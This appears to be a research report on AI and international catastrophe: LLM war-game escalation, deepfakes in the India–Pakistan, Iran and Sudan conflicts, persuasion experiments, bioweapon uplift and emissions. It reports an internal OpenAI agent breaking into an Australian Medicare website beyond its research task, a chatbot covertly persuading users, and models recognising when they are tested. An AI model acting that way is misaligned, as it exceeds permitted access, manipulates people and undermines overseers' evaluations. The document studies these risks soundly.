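Most of the other models launched nearly every time in any language, and GPT-5.2 launched in every English run. Yet GPT-5.2 was also one of the models that recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time in the benchmark, and it never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war in Payne's games. The same model can appear peaceful or aggressive depending on what the researchers ask and what they reward, so none of these percentages is a good estimate of what it would recommend in a real crisis.

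This sensitivity can also make models safer. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral-7B. When they told it to write some thoughts about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Reducing the randomness of its answers lowered the score by up to 48%. They conclude that it is too early to restrict the use of language models in national security.

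The results show that some escalation in these games is easy to prevent. But the study tested only one small model, with ten runs for each setting, and did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. An official who wanted to look tough could presumably change the instructions to encourage escalation just as easily.

Developers have since replaced the models in all of these studies with stronger ones, but stronger models may not judge crises more like people do. In Lamparth and colleagues' game, GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The more capable GPT-4 matched the experts on only 10, and GPT-4o on 9.

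### Playing a leader and advising one

War games in which a model plays a president probably exaggerate its influence on any single decision, because the model decides what happens, whereas officials can question a real adviser's recommendation, ignore it or ask somebody else. The games also miss some of the ways advice influences decisions. A model that summarises intelligence can make an attack seem likely without recommending anything, and the order in which it lists options may affect which ones officials discuss.

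The aircraft identification experiments measure how people respond to advice, but not to advice about war and peace. A more useful study would give teams of experts the same simulated crisis, some with a model's recommendations and some without. If the advised teams escalated more or considered fewer options, that would be much stronger evidence than another game between models. Researchers could also give some teams deliberately bad advice to see how often they noticed.

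It is also unclear what happens when both governments consult similar systems. In Payne's games, two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and finished after seven. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals. Each pair played only one game, in different scenarios, so the difference may be due to chance or to the scenario. Still, the results suggest that having the same adviser on both sides would not reliably calm or inflame a crisis.

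### Whether better analysis could calm a crisis

The strongest argument for using AI in a crisis is that people make terrible mistakes without it. They misread signals, forget options and become too sure of one explanation. Software that compared satellite, radar and weather data could have shown Soviet commanders in 1983 that they were probably looking at sunlight. It might also have shown the crew of the Vincennes more clearly that the aircraft was climbing along a civilian route.

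*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article by Leo Keay for the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that AI could help leaders see where a conflict tends to get out of control and where they could contain it. Keay gives a language model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, has it weigh escalation against restraint, and repeats the exercise hundreds of times. The aim is to find possible paths through a crisis, not to predict which one will happen. In these simulations, countries tend to use nuclear weapons first when they are about to lose a regional war, well before their own survival is at stake. The strikes are usually limited, and the most common results are stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining. Exercises with human participants led Keay to a similar conclusion about when leaders might use nuclear weapons.

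This could help a government avoid pushing a nuclear-armed opponent towards that kind of defeat. It could also be dangerous if leaders concluded that a limited nuclear war would probably stay limited. Two nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war, so nobody can check that finding against experience. Hundreds of simulations that draw on the same doctrines and assumptions can all be wrong in the same way.

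Advice to stay calm may not be enough if only one side follows it. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2's restraint led opponents to believe they could safely escalate. The rules of the games encouraged escalation, but a real government might also worry that a rival would exploit its caution, much as a state in an assurance game fears being the only one to hold back. Analysis would be more useful if it helped each side understand what the other feared and find an offer both could accept.

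Governments also have to decide how to use the time that AI saves. If software can check a missile warning in one minute, a leader can spend the next ten waiting for radar data and calling the rival government. But if the rival knows the same software can prepare a strike in that minute, it may feel it has no time to wait for the call.

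## False information between governments and publics

AI could make it harder for leaders to confirm who they are talking to when they phone a rival in a crisis, and to persuade voters, generals and party colleagues to accept any deal they reach. It could do this by producing convincing falsehoods, including deepfakes, which are recordings or images that AI has made or altered to show something that never happened.

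AI-generated fakes could mislead leaders about events. They could also turn a public against compromise, leaving its leaders afraid to make a deal they would otherwise accept. And once people know how easy fakes are to make, a guilty government can dismiss real evidence as fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend".

### Fooling a leader

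To start a war by fooling a leader, a fake would have to reach the leader or a close adviser and get past the intelligence staff who check incoming information. The leader would have to change their mind about something important, such as whether an attack has begun, and act before anyone corrected the mistake. The other side would then have to retaliate. Faulty military software could mislead a leader in much the same way, but someone who makes a fake can choose when to release it.

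In mid-June 2025, an unknown person opened a Signal account with a display name that looked like the official email address of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio. According to a State Department cable described in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*, the impostor contacted at least five people on the encrypted messaging app, including three foreign ministers, and left voicemails for at least two of them in an AI imitation of Rubio's voice. Goldman (2025), in *How a deepfake of Marco Rubio exposed the alarming ease of AI voice scams*, writes that cloning a voice takes only 15 to 30 seconds of recorded speech.

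There is no public evidence that the AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio fooled anyone. One official told the Associated Press that the hoaxes were unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated" (Lee, 2025, *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*). The only official decision known to have followed was the State Department's decision to warn its embassies and foreign governments. The impostor reportedly wanted sensitive information or access to accounts, so even a successful hoax would probably have been closer to espionage than to a diplomatic crisis.

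In December 2016 a much cruder fake, made without AI, fooled Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif. It was a news article in which an Israeli politician threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Asif responded by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel replied that the story was false, and the matter ended there.

Sceptics have their strongest case here, because governments have intelligence services, secure channels and their own sensors. An air force can check whether it has lost two jets without relying on social media. But these checks take time, and a leader who fears losing the country's missiles may have only minutes to decide.

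A fake might do the most harm by seeming to confirm an honest mistake. Suppose a leader receives a missile warning that has a 9% chance of being real, then sees a video of an explosion at an air base. If the leader thinks such a video is ten times as likely to appear during a real attack as during a false alarm, their estimate that the attack is real should rise from 9% to about 50%. A leader who knew that anyone could have made the video in minutes should barely change the estimate. No case like this is publicly known.

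### Making compromise unpopular

A falsehood can also do damage without fooling any official. It has to make many people angry enough at the other side, or suspicious enough of a deal, that their leader expects to suffer politically for compromising. The leader has to fear that more than the consequences of continuing the dispute, and the dispute has to be one that could end in disaster.

The bargaining model of war shows how much public anger it would take to prevent a deal. In the example with two equal states, each expects 0.4 from fighting over a prize worth 1. If fakes make both publics so hostile that either leader would lose the equivalent of 0.15 by signing any deal, each leader needs at least 0.55 to sign. Their demands total 1.1, more than the prize is worth, so no deal is possible. If only one public is this hostile, the demands total 0.95 and a deal is still possible.

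Politicians stirred up this kind of anger long before AI. In July 1870 the Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck shortened a telegram about a meeting between his king and the French ambassador so that it read like an exchange of insults, then released it to the press. Crowds in Paris called for war, and France declared it within a week. The French government had its own reasons for wanting a confrontation, so it is hard to know how much the telegram contributed to the decision.

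#### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 7 May 2025, India began strikes on Pakistan, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. That night a video spread in which Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, seemed to admit losing two fighter jets. The video reached prime-time television debates, according to The News Minute's *Deepfakes, voice clones and AI images amplified disinformation on India-Pak conflict*. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, found that news outlets had published reports based on it and then deleted them. On 9 May, Chatterjee (2025) showed in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* that the voice was AI-generated and didn't match the lip movements.

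After the ceasefire, another deepfake showed President Trump saying that India had broken it with a drone attack on Pakistani civilians. Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* (2025) reported more than 344,000 views on Facebook. This fake came closer to being dangerous, because people who think the enemy has broken a ceasefire have a reason to want their own side to break it too.

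Neither video is known to have changed an official decision in India or Pakistan. The video of the spokesman may not have made war more likely, since a government can stop fighting more easily when its public thinks it has won.

Much of the false material in that conflict involved no AI. Global Voices' *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars* (2026) describes complaints that six Indian channels passed off footage from Gaza and four-year-old videos of Israel's missile defences as Indian military action. An Indian security official anonymously told *The Washington Post* that spreading misinformation was a deliberate tactic and had backfired. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler note in *Beyond Credibility* that other kinds of misleading video are more common than deepfakes.

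AI lets people fabricate footage of a named person saying specific words within hours of an event, whereas old footage could not show a Pakistani general admitting to that night's losses. AI also makes it easy to keep producing false material after the fighting stops. When an Indian pilot died in a crash at the Dubai Air Show later that year, a deepfake of India's air chief criticising his own government appeared within hours. Fact-checkers at BOOM traced it to a cluster of accounts, apparently based in Pakistan, that had been posting such material since May.

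#### Iran and Sudan

The wars involving Iran produced many deepfakes. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), an American think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, cites a *New York Times* count of more than 110 separate pro-Iranian deepfakes in two weeks of March 2026. Old footage still circulated alongside them. In October, Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of 'US strikes on Iran'* (2026) found clips from Lebanon and Gaza mixed with fakes in one video.

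In March 2024, during Sudan's civil war, a recording was posted that appeared to capture the army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, discussing military operations with his deputy. The man who posted it accused al-Burhan of orchestrating an attack on civilians, but Sudanese fact-checkers found that the recording was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined the comments on it. Most commenters distrusted the recording, which supports the sceptics' view that audiences discount what they see, but only 10.3% of the comments raised the possibility of AI. Commenters mostly judged the recording by who had posted it and whether it suited their politics, and someone who rejects a fake for those reasons would also reject a genuine recording.

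No government is known to have changed a decision because of the fakes in either conflict, but such an effect would be hard to detect. An official who turned down a deal for fear of public anger would rarely say so, and would be even less likely to know how much of the anger came from fakes.

### What the persuasion experiments measured

Researchers can't randomly assign falsehoods to countries at war. The best experiments instead test whether AI can change people's minds about policies and donations.

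*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat.

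| Persuader | Change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

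The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds whether or not the claims were true, and participants could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false.

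In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the 6.6-pence increase from a conversation with a professional canvasser.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

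#### Persuasion in ordinary use

All these people had agreed to discuss a set topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. The researchers paid 3,160 people to use a chatbot they had built for everyday tasks, and after four weeks randomly divided them into groups. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally over the next eight weeks. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

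The covert campaign moved support for paying everyone $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a fuller three-question measure, the covert campaign's effect was just detectable and about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

The main problem was that the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances. When the chatbot did raise it, the relevant sentences totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users also rated the persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

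Timing may explain some of the gap, since Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among people with an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was nearly three times as large as in the whole group, though still less than a third of the open effect. The comparison is rough because the researchers did not randomly assign who had a recent opening.

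#### From basic income to war

Neither 1 nor 21 is an estimate of how many points AI could move a country towards war. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it. People whose relatives are under fire are probably harder to persuade, although a dispute over a distant island might at first be as obscure to most voters as basic income.

Nobody argued the other side in these experiments, either, whereas in a public fight over a treaty both sides would have AI, newspapers and politicians. Leaders also weigh more than voters' opinions. A 21-point swing would decide almost any referendum, but the US Senate approves treaties by a two-thirds vote, and senators have parties, donors and advisers to think about. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is real behaviour, but it is weak evidence of whether someone would punish a president for accepting a ceasefire.

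The experiments could understate or overstate the danger, depending on timing. An effect that fades within months would do little to a two-year treaty debate, but it could last through a week-long crisis. Getting people to have the conversation would be difficult, however. Velez and colleagues' study took place a few months after American strikes on Iran, and only 0.7% of its conversations concerned that war.

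### Calling the truth a fake

When genuine evidence shows that a government has broken an agreement or killed civilians, the government can claim that AI made it. The benefit it gains from this doubt is called the liar's dividend. If allies, judges or voters become unsure and do nothing, the government carries on, and other countries may conclude that they can break agreements without consequences. This would lead to catastrophe only if it wrecked an agreement that was holding back something very dangerous, or hid preparations for an attack until it was too late to respond.

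*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments on more than 15,000 American adults that tested how the public responds when politicians call real scandals fake. Participants learned about a real scandal in which a politician had said something embarrassing. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician called the story fake and either stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more or blamed political opponents.

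The lie worked against written reports, and it worked better than apologising. In one experiment, it cut the share of people who refused to support the politician from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. It mostly failed against video, although blaming opponents had a modest effect in a November 2022 experiment.

Video may protect the truth less well now, because those experiments ended before realistic AI video became common. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that a politician could discredit a genuine recording by calling it a deepfake. Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Believing*, found that realistic AI videos made people less confident in authentic ones.

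None of these experiments involved a war crime or a treaty, but people have dismissed real evidence in war. On 28 February 2026, American strikes hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, mostly of children. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, some opposition accounts abroad called it AI-generated, but investigators later confirmed it was real. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), who describe the case in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, think Iran's long record of official lies helped make the denial believable. No official decision is known to have changed because of the denial.

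Doubt can also endanger people directly. During the June 2025 attacks on Iran, fake emergency alerts circulated alongside real warnings, and Alimardani and Rigot write that many people in Tehran couldn't tell which to believe. The real warnings were often vague or inaccurate too, so AI worsened an existing problem.

A case in Gabon came closest to changing who governs a country. Schiff and colleagues write that a video of the president looking healthy was alleged to be a deepfake, and that this allegation helped spur a failed coup. The president had had a stroke, so the plotters had other reasons to think he was weak.

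Courts are vulnerable in a different way. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) points out that a commander could tell the International Criminal Court that a recording of an unlawful order is a voice clone, and that this claim can be useful as a procedural move even if it doesn't convince the judges.

Governments should be harder to confuse than publics. In October 1962 the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations dismissed American evidence of missiles in Cuba as false. He had some grounds for suspicion, because 18 months earlier the American ambassador had unwittingly shown the UN a photograph of a CIA bomber painted to look Cuban. The denial made little difference, because the Soviet government knew the missiles were there and America's main allies trusted the evidence. False information endangers a treaty more when most of its members have no satellites or inspectors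 of their own and must rely on a rival's pictures.

### What hotlines and signatures can repair

Impersonation is the easiest problem to fix. Signal encrypts messages, but it doesn't check that an account belongs to the person whose name is on it. Two years before the Rubio case, the American think tank Brookings (2023) warned that governments would need reliable ways to authenticate both public and private messages.

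A digital signature is one way to verify a message. The sender's device uses a secret key to compute a code from the message, and the recipient checks the code with a matching public key. If anyone alters a word, the check fails. An impostor who clones the sender's voice still can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. Older methods also work, such as calling back on a number agreed in advance.

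An authenticated hotline lets a government ask its rival about a suspicious video before responding. In May 2025, senior Indian and Pakistani officers agreed to a ceasefire by telephone while fakes were spreading online. But a hotline confirms only who is speaking, so a general can still lie over a secure line, and a leader who expects lies will learn little from a denial. It also doesn't help the public, because they never hear the call.

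For the public, engineers have proposed provenance marks, signatures that a camera or editing program attaches to a file to record where it came from and whether anyone has changed it. These marks could make it much harder to dismiss a signed recording as AI-made, but they would not show whether the scene was staged or the caption is accurate.

Signatures could make unsigned recordings less believable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows this by treating credibility as a probability. Suppose 80 genuine recordings and 20 fakes are in circulation, all unsigned. A recording picked at random has an 80% chance of being genuine. If 60 of the genuine ones are then signed, 20 genuine recordings and 20 fakes remain unsigned, so the chance that an unsigned one is genuine falls to 50%. If 76 are signed, it falls to about 17%.

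Footage of a massacre might lack a digital signature because civilians filmed it on old phones, or because a witness removed the signature to avoid being traced. Investigators would still have to check such footage slowly, by comparing it with satellite images and other videos of the same place.

Labeling known fakes only partly counters their influence. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports three experiments in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. A specific warning that the video was fake reduced its effect, but even viewers who said they believed the warning were more inclined to think the person guilty. A government that quickly exposes a fake atrocity may therefore still face an angrier public.

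## Weaker responses to pandemics, climate change and other shared dangers

AI could reduce public trust in institutions whose main work has nothing to do with AI, such as health ministries and climate negotiations. For example, a government that can't convince its public that an atrocity video is fake may also struggle to convince people that a vaccine is safe. AI could also draw money and attention away from these institutions, give them extra problems to handle, and make them depend on AI companies for information.

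Researchers and journalists have documented some early steps in these four mechanisms. The later steps, in which a weakened institution fails to stop a catastrophe, are all inferences.

| How AI could weaken a response | What someone has measured or documented | What is still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry over AI takes money and attention | Britain cut foreign aid to pay for defence | AI rivalry causes similar cuts |
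| AI adds to the problems that existing agreements must handle | Data centres use more electricity, and some companies' emissions have risen | Governments give up on agreements as a result |
| Officials depend on companies for information | Australia learned of a breach almost three months late, from the company whose agent caused it | A similar delay makes a much larger emergency worse |
| Institutions lose public trust or human expertise | Doctors found fewer growths on their own after getting used to AI | Whole agencies lose the ability to respond |

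### Money and attention

In February 2025 the British government announced that it would cut foreign aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to pay for more defence spending. Aid helps poorer countries detect outbreaks and vaccinate people, so the plan would take money from work on a shared danger to fund a rivalry, in this case with Russia. AI had little to do with the decision, and no government is known to have made a similar cut to pay for an AI race.

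The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts announced investment in data centres at hundreds of billions of dollars. Most of that is private money, which investors would otherwise have put into other businesses, not into pandemic preparedness. Some of the institutions that guard against catastrophe also need so little money that AI spending can't explain why they are short of it. Toby Ord pointed out in *The Precipice* that the office supporting the treaty against biological weapons had four employees and a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

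AI now takes up some of leaders' limited time, but it is hard to measure how much attention this diverts from other dangers. Bengio and colleagues dropped environmental impacts, which their 2025 report had covered, from the 2026 edition to concentrate on dangers from the most capable systems. They left the wider questions to other bodies, including a United Nations panel, so this looks more like a division of labour than neglect. Staffing records would be better evidence of diversion, since they could show whether governments are moving experienced people from disease or climate offices to AI offices without replacing them.

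### A weapons treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its nearly 190 members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It has no verification system or inspectors, and no agency can demand to see inside a laboratory. Members are supposed to exchange yearly declarations about such things as high-security laboratories and vaccine factories, but many don't send them, and nobody checks the ones that arrive. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

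The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a vast biological weapons programme. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. Diplomats spent much of the 1990s drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose defence and commercial secrets.

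AI did not cause the convention's weakness, but it could make that weakness more dangerous by helping individuals who want to cause an outbreak and by making governments more suspicious of one another.

#### Help for individuals

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025. The companies' tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons, which is a much weaker finding than observing such help. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes reassuring results harder to trust.

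In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 model answered practical laboratory questions better than 94% of the expert virologists who took the test. But answering questions is different from doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with language models and the internet and others with the internet alone. Only 5.2% of those with language models finished the core tasks, against 6.6% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, so a small benefit is possible.

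That trial used models from mid-2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones. In October 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which measure how much a model helps people with biological work, and had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons (reprinted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). His statement is much less informative than the trial because it doesn't include the size of the effect or details of how serious the attempts were. The change from no clear benefit to "concerning" results is consistent with the progress in models since 2025. Nobody has publicly shown that an AI system helped someone carry out a biological attack.

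#### Suspicion between governments

A government's peaceful use of AI can still frighten its neighbours. Suppose a country builds an automated laboratory to design vaccines. A rival can't tell whether the laboratory is also working on weapons, because much of the equipment and knowledge would be the same. The rival starts a secret programme to find out what an attacker could do, and when the first country learns of it, that country becomes more suspicious too. This is another case of the security dilemma, and the Biological Weapons Convention provides no inspectors who could check what either side is doing.

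AI's effect on this suspicion may change as the technology spreads. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has a secret weapons programme, then discovers that the rival has an advanced AI laboratory for studying diseases. If 90% of countries with weapons programmes would have such a laboratory, but only 30% of peaceful countries would, the government should raise its estimate to 25%. If 80% of peaceful countries later have one too, the same discovery should raise the estimate only to 11%. The laboratory would then be little reason for alarm, but it would also be a good place to hide a weapons programme. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how AI affects governments' suspicions about biology.

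Earlier cases show that suspicion can persist without proof. Former Soviet weapons scientists later said they had assumed that the United States was secretly continuing the biological weapons programme it gave up in 1969. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running military biological work in Ukraine and asked the Security Council for an investigation. Only Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Because the proposal failed, the Council did not investigate, and the vote gave people who believed the accusation no evidence against it.

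AI could also weaken the response to a natural outbreak. A country that expects its rivals to accuse it of making a virus has a reason to delay sharing samples and data. It is reasonable to guess that more outbreaks will attract such accusations if AI makes engineered viruses seem more plausible. But AI played no part in the bitter dispute over the origin of COVID-19 or in the United States' departure from the World Health Organization in January 2026.

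The convention's existing procedures are poorly suited to this problem. Its declaration forms date from the 1980s and 1990s, with some later revisions, and cover buildings, outbreaks and vaccine production. Software that helps to design biological material can run in an ordinary data centre, and its developers may publish it for anyone to download. In September 2025 President Trump proposed using AI to verify compliance with the convention, but even a better verification tool would need governments to be willing to disclose information.

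### Electricity, emissions and broken pledges

Climate change requires a different kind of agreement, because governments can measure emissions far more easily than they can find a hidden laboratory. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. That includes all their uses, such as storing photographs and running websites. Their electricity use had been growing by about 12% a year, which would bring it to about 520 terawatt-hours in 2026. The IEA expected it to reach 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, just under 3% of the world's total.

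Generating electricity for data centres released about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, roughly 0.5% of the world's energy-related emissions of about 37.8 billion tonnes. Even in the IEA's scenario of very fast growth, that share stays below 1.5% over the following decade.

AI could also save energy, for example by running factories and power grids more efficiently. The IEA calculated that widespread use of existing AI applications could cut energy-related emissions by about 5% in 2035. A third of that cut would outweigh the data centres' own emissions. But the IEA warned that nothing under way at the time would ensure such wide use, and cheaper energy services could lead people to use more of them. Data centres are already producing emissions, while the savings depend on decisions by thousands of factory operators, utilities and building owners.

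The larger worry for coordination is that AI's demand for electricity could weaken climate commitments. Two of the biggest AI companies had made unusually ambitious ones.

| Company | Pledge for 2030 | Emissions in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Cut emissions to half their 2019 level | 51% above 2019 |
| Microsoft | Remove more carbon than it emits | 23% above 2020 |

These figures come from the companies' 2025 environmental reports. AI isn't responsible for the whole increase, and much of it came from suppliers and construction, not from running the computers. Google's report says emissions from the energy its data centres used fell by 12% in 2024 while their electricity consumption rose by 27%, because it bought more clean power. The 11.5 million tonnes that Google counts towards its target are about 0.03% of the world's energy-related emissions, so the failure matters more as evidence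 about voluntary promises than for its direct effect on the climate. Both companies made their pledges before the AI boom, neither faces a penalty for missing them, and both would have risked falling behind competitors by building fewer data centres. Voluntary safety commitments also lack penalties, and keeping them can also put a company behind its competitors.

#### Whether governments have backed down

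North Carolina is one of the clearer examples of a government weakening a climate commitment while AI demand grew. A 2021 state law aimed to cut carbon emissions from power stations to 70% below their 2005 level by 2030. In July 2025 the legislature overrode the governor's veto to remove that target, but kept a goal of carbon neutrality by 2050. Duke Energy, the main utility, had already told regulators to expect much faster growth in demand, partly because of data centres. AI demand was one of several pressures for the change. Supporters argued mainly that removing the target would lower electricity bills, and many of them had never liked it.

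National governments offer weaker examples, and none is publicly known to have abandoned an international climate commitment because of AI. President Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris climate agreement in his first term, long before the AI boom, and did so again on his first day back in office. Three months later, he signed an executive order promoting coal that listed AI data centres as one reason the country needed more electricity. AI seems to have given the administration another argument for a policy it already favoured.

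Heavy AI demand can also push a government to write stricter rules. In Ireland, data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, far above the world average. In December 2025, the country's energy regulator decided that large new ones must eventually match 80% of their yearly demand with new renewable power generated in Ireland. The most convincing evidence that AI weakens climate commitments would be a government with a good record on emissions dropping a target and giving data centres as the main reason.

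### The Medicare breach

Governments often can't see what an AI company's systems are doing. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

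Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the next three months from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review spanning billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address where the public can report security problems. Staff there found the message the next afternoon in a daily check, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and informed the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

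| Delay | Length |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days |
| From the internal record to OpenAI's email | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese described the Medicare breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman, and that three other government systems may have been compromised.

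The known harm was small. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information, or that it deleted anything. But in the first days, the Australian government had little to go on except the company's account of its own agent. OpenAI also had some control over when the public heard about the breach, and officials worried that it would announce the breach before they were ready.

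A human hacker would probably never have written to Services Australia, and a government agency can take months to notice an ordinary break-in. In that respect, the company's records were an advantage. AI made a difference because nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack, so the police had no suspicious person to watch beforehand, and because only OpenAI could have found this run among billions.

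The nine-day delay inside the government is more worrying for other emergencies. Such a delay is tolerable for a statistics website, but an outbreak that doubles every three days would grow eightfold in that time. The breach shows that an urgent warning can get stuck in an inbox when it comes from an unfamiliar source and looks like a routine bug report. Australia might not handle an outbreak so slowly, since health officials have separate channels for reporting disease.

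The Australian government has since set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and planned AI safety legislation for 2027. This takes officials' time, but it may also make the next response quicker.

### Evidence the public cannot see

Outside evaluators are meant to reduce this dependence on companies' own accounts. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covered its models up to 15 July, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February.

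METR reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version, which contained material missing from the public one. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

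A careful reader of the public version could therefore have been more reassured than the reviewers were. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, so the public saw the critical findings only because the company allowed it. Anthropic used neither right, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes in response to its comments, which did not alter their conclusions.

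On 15 October, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), saying it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used far more private data than the October review had, but this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly.

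METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk from automated research, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets these thresholds itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026) updates two of them, one for automated AI research and the other for new biological and chemical weapons.

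Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of verifying and auditing AI companies. Accountants can audit a company because they agree on how to measure profit, but there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. An auditor's verdict therefore depends heavily on judgement. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, concludes that the evidence should be public so that other researchers can challenge it and develop standards.

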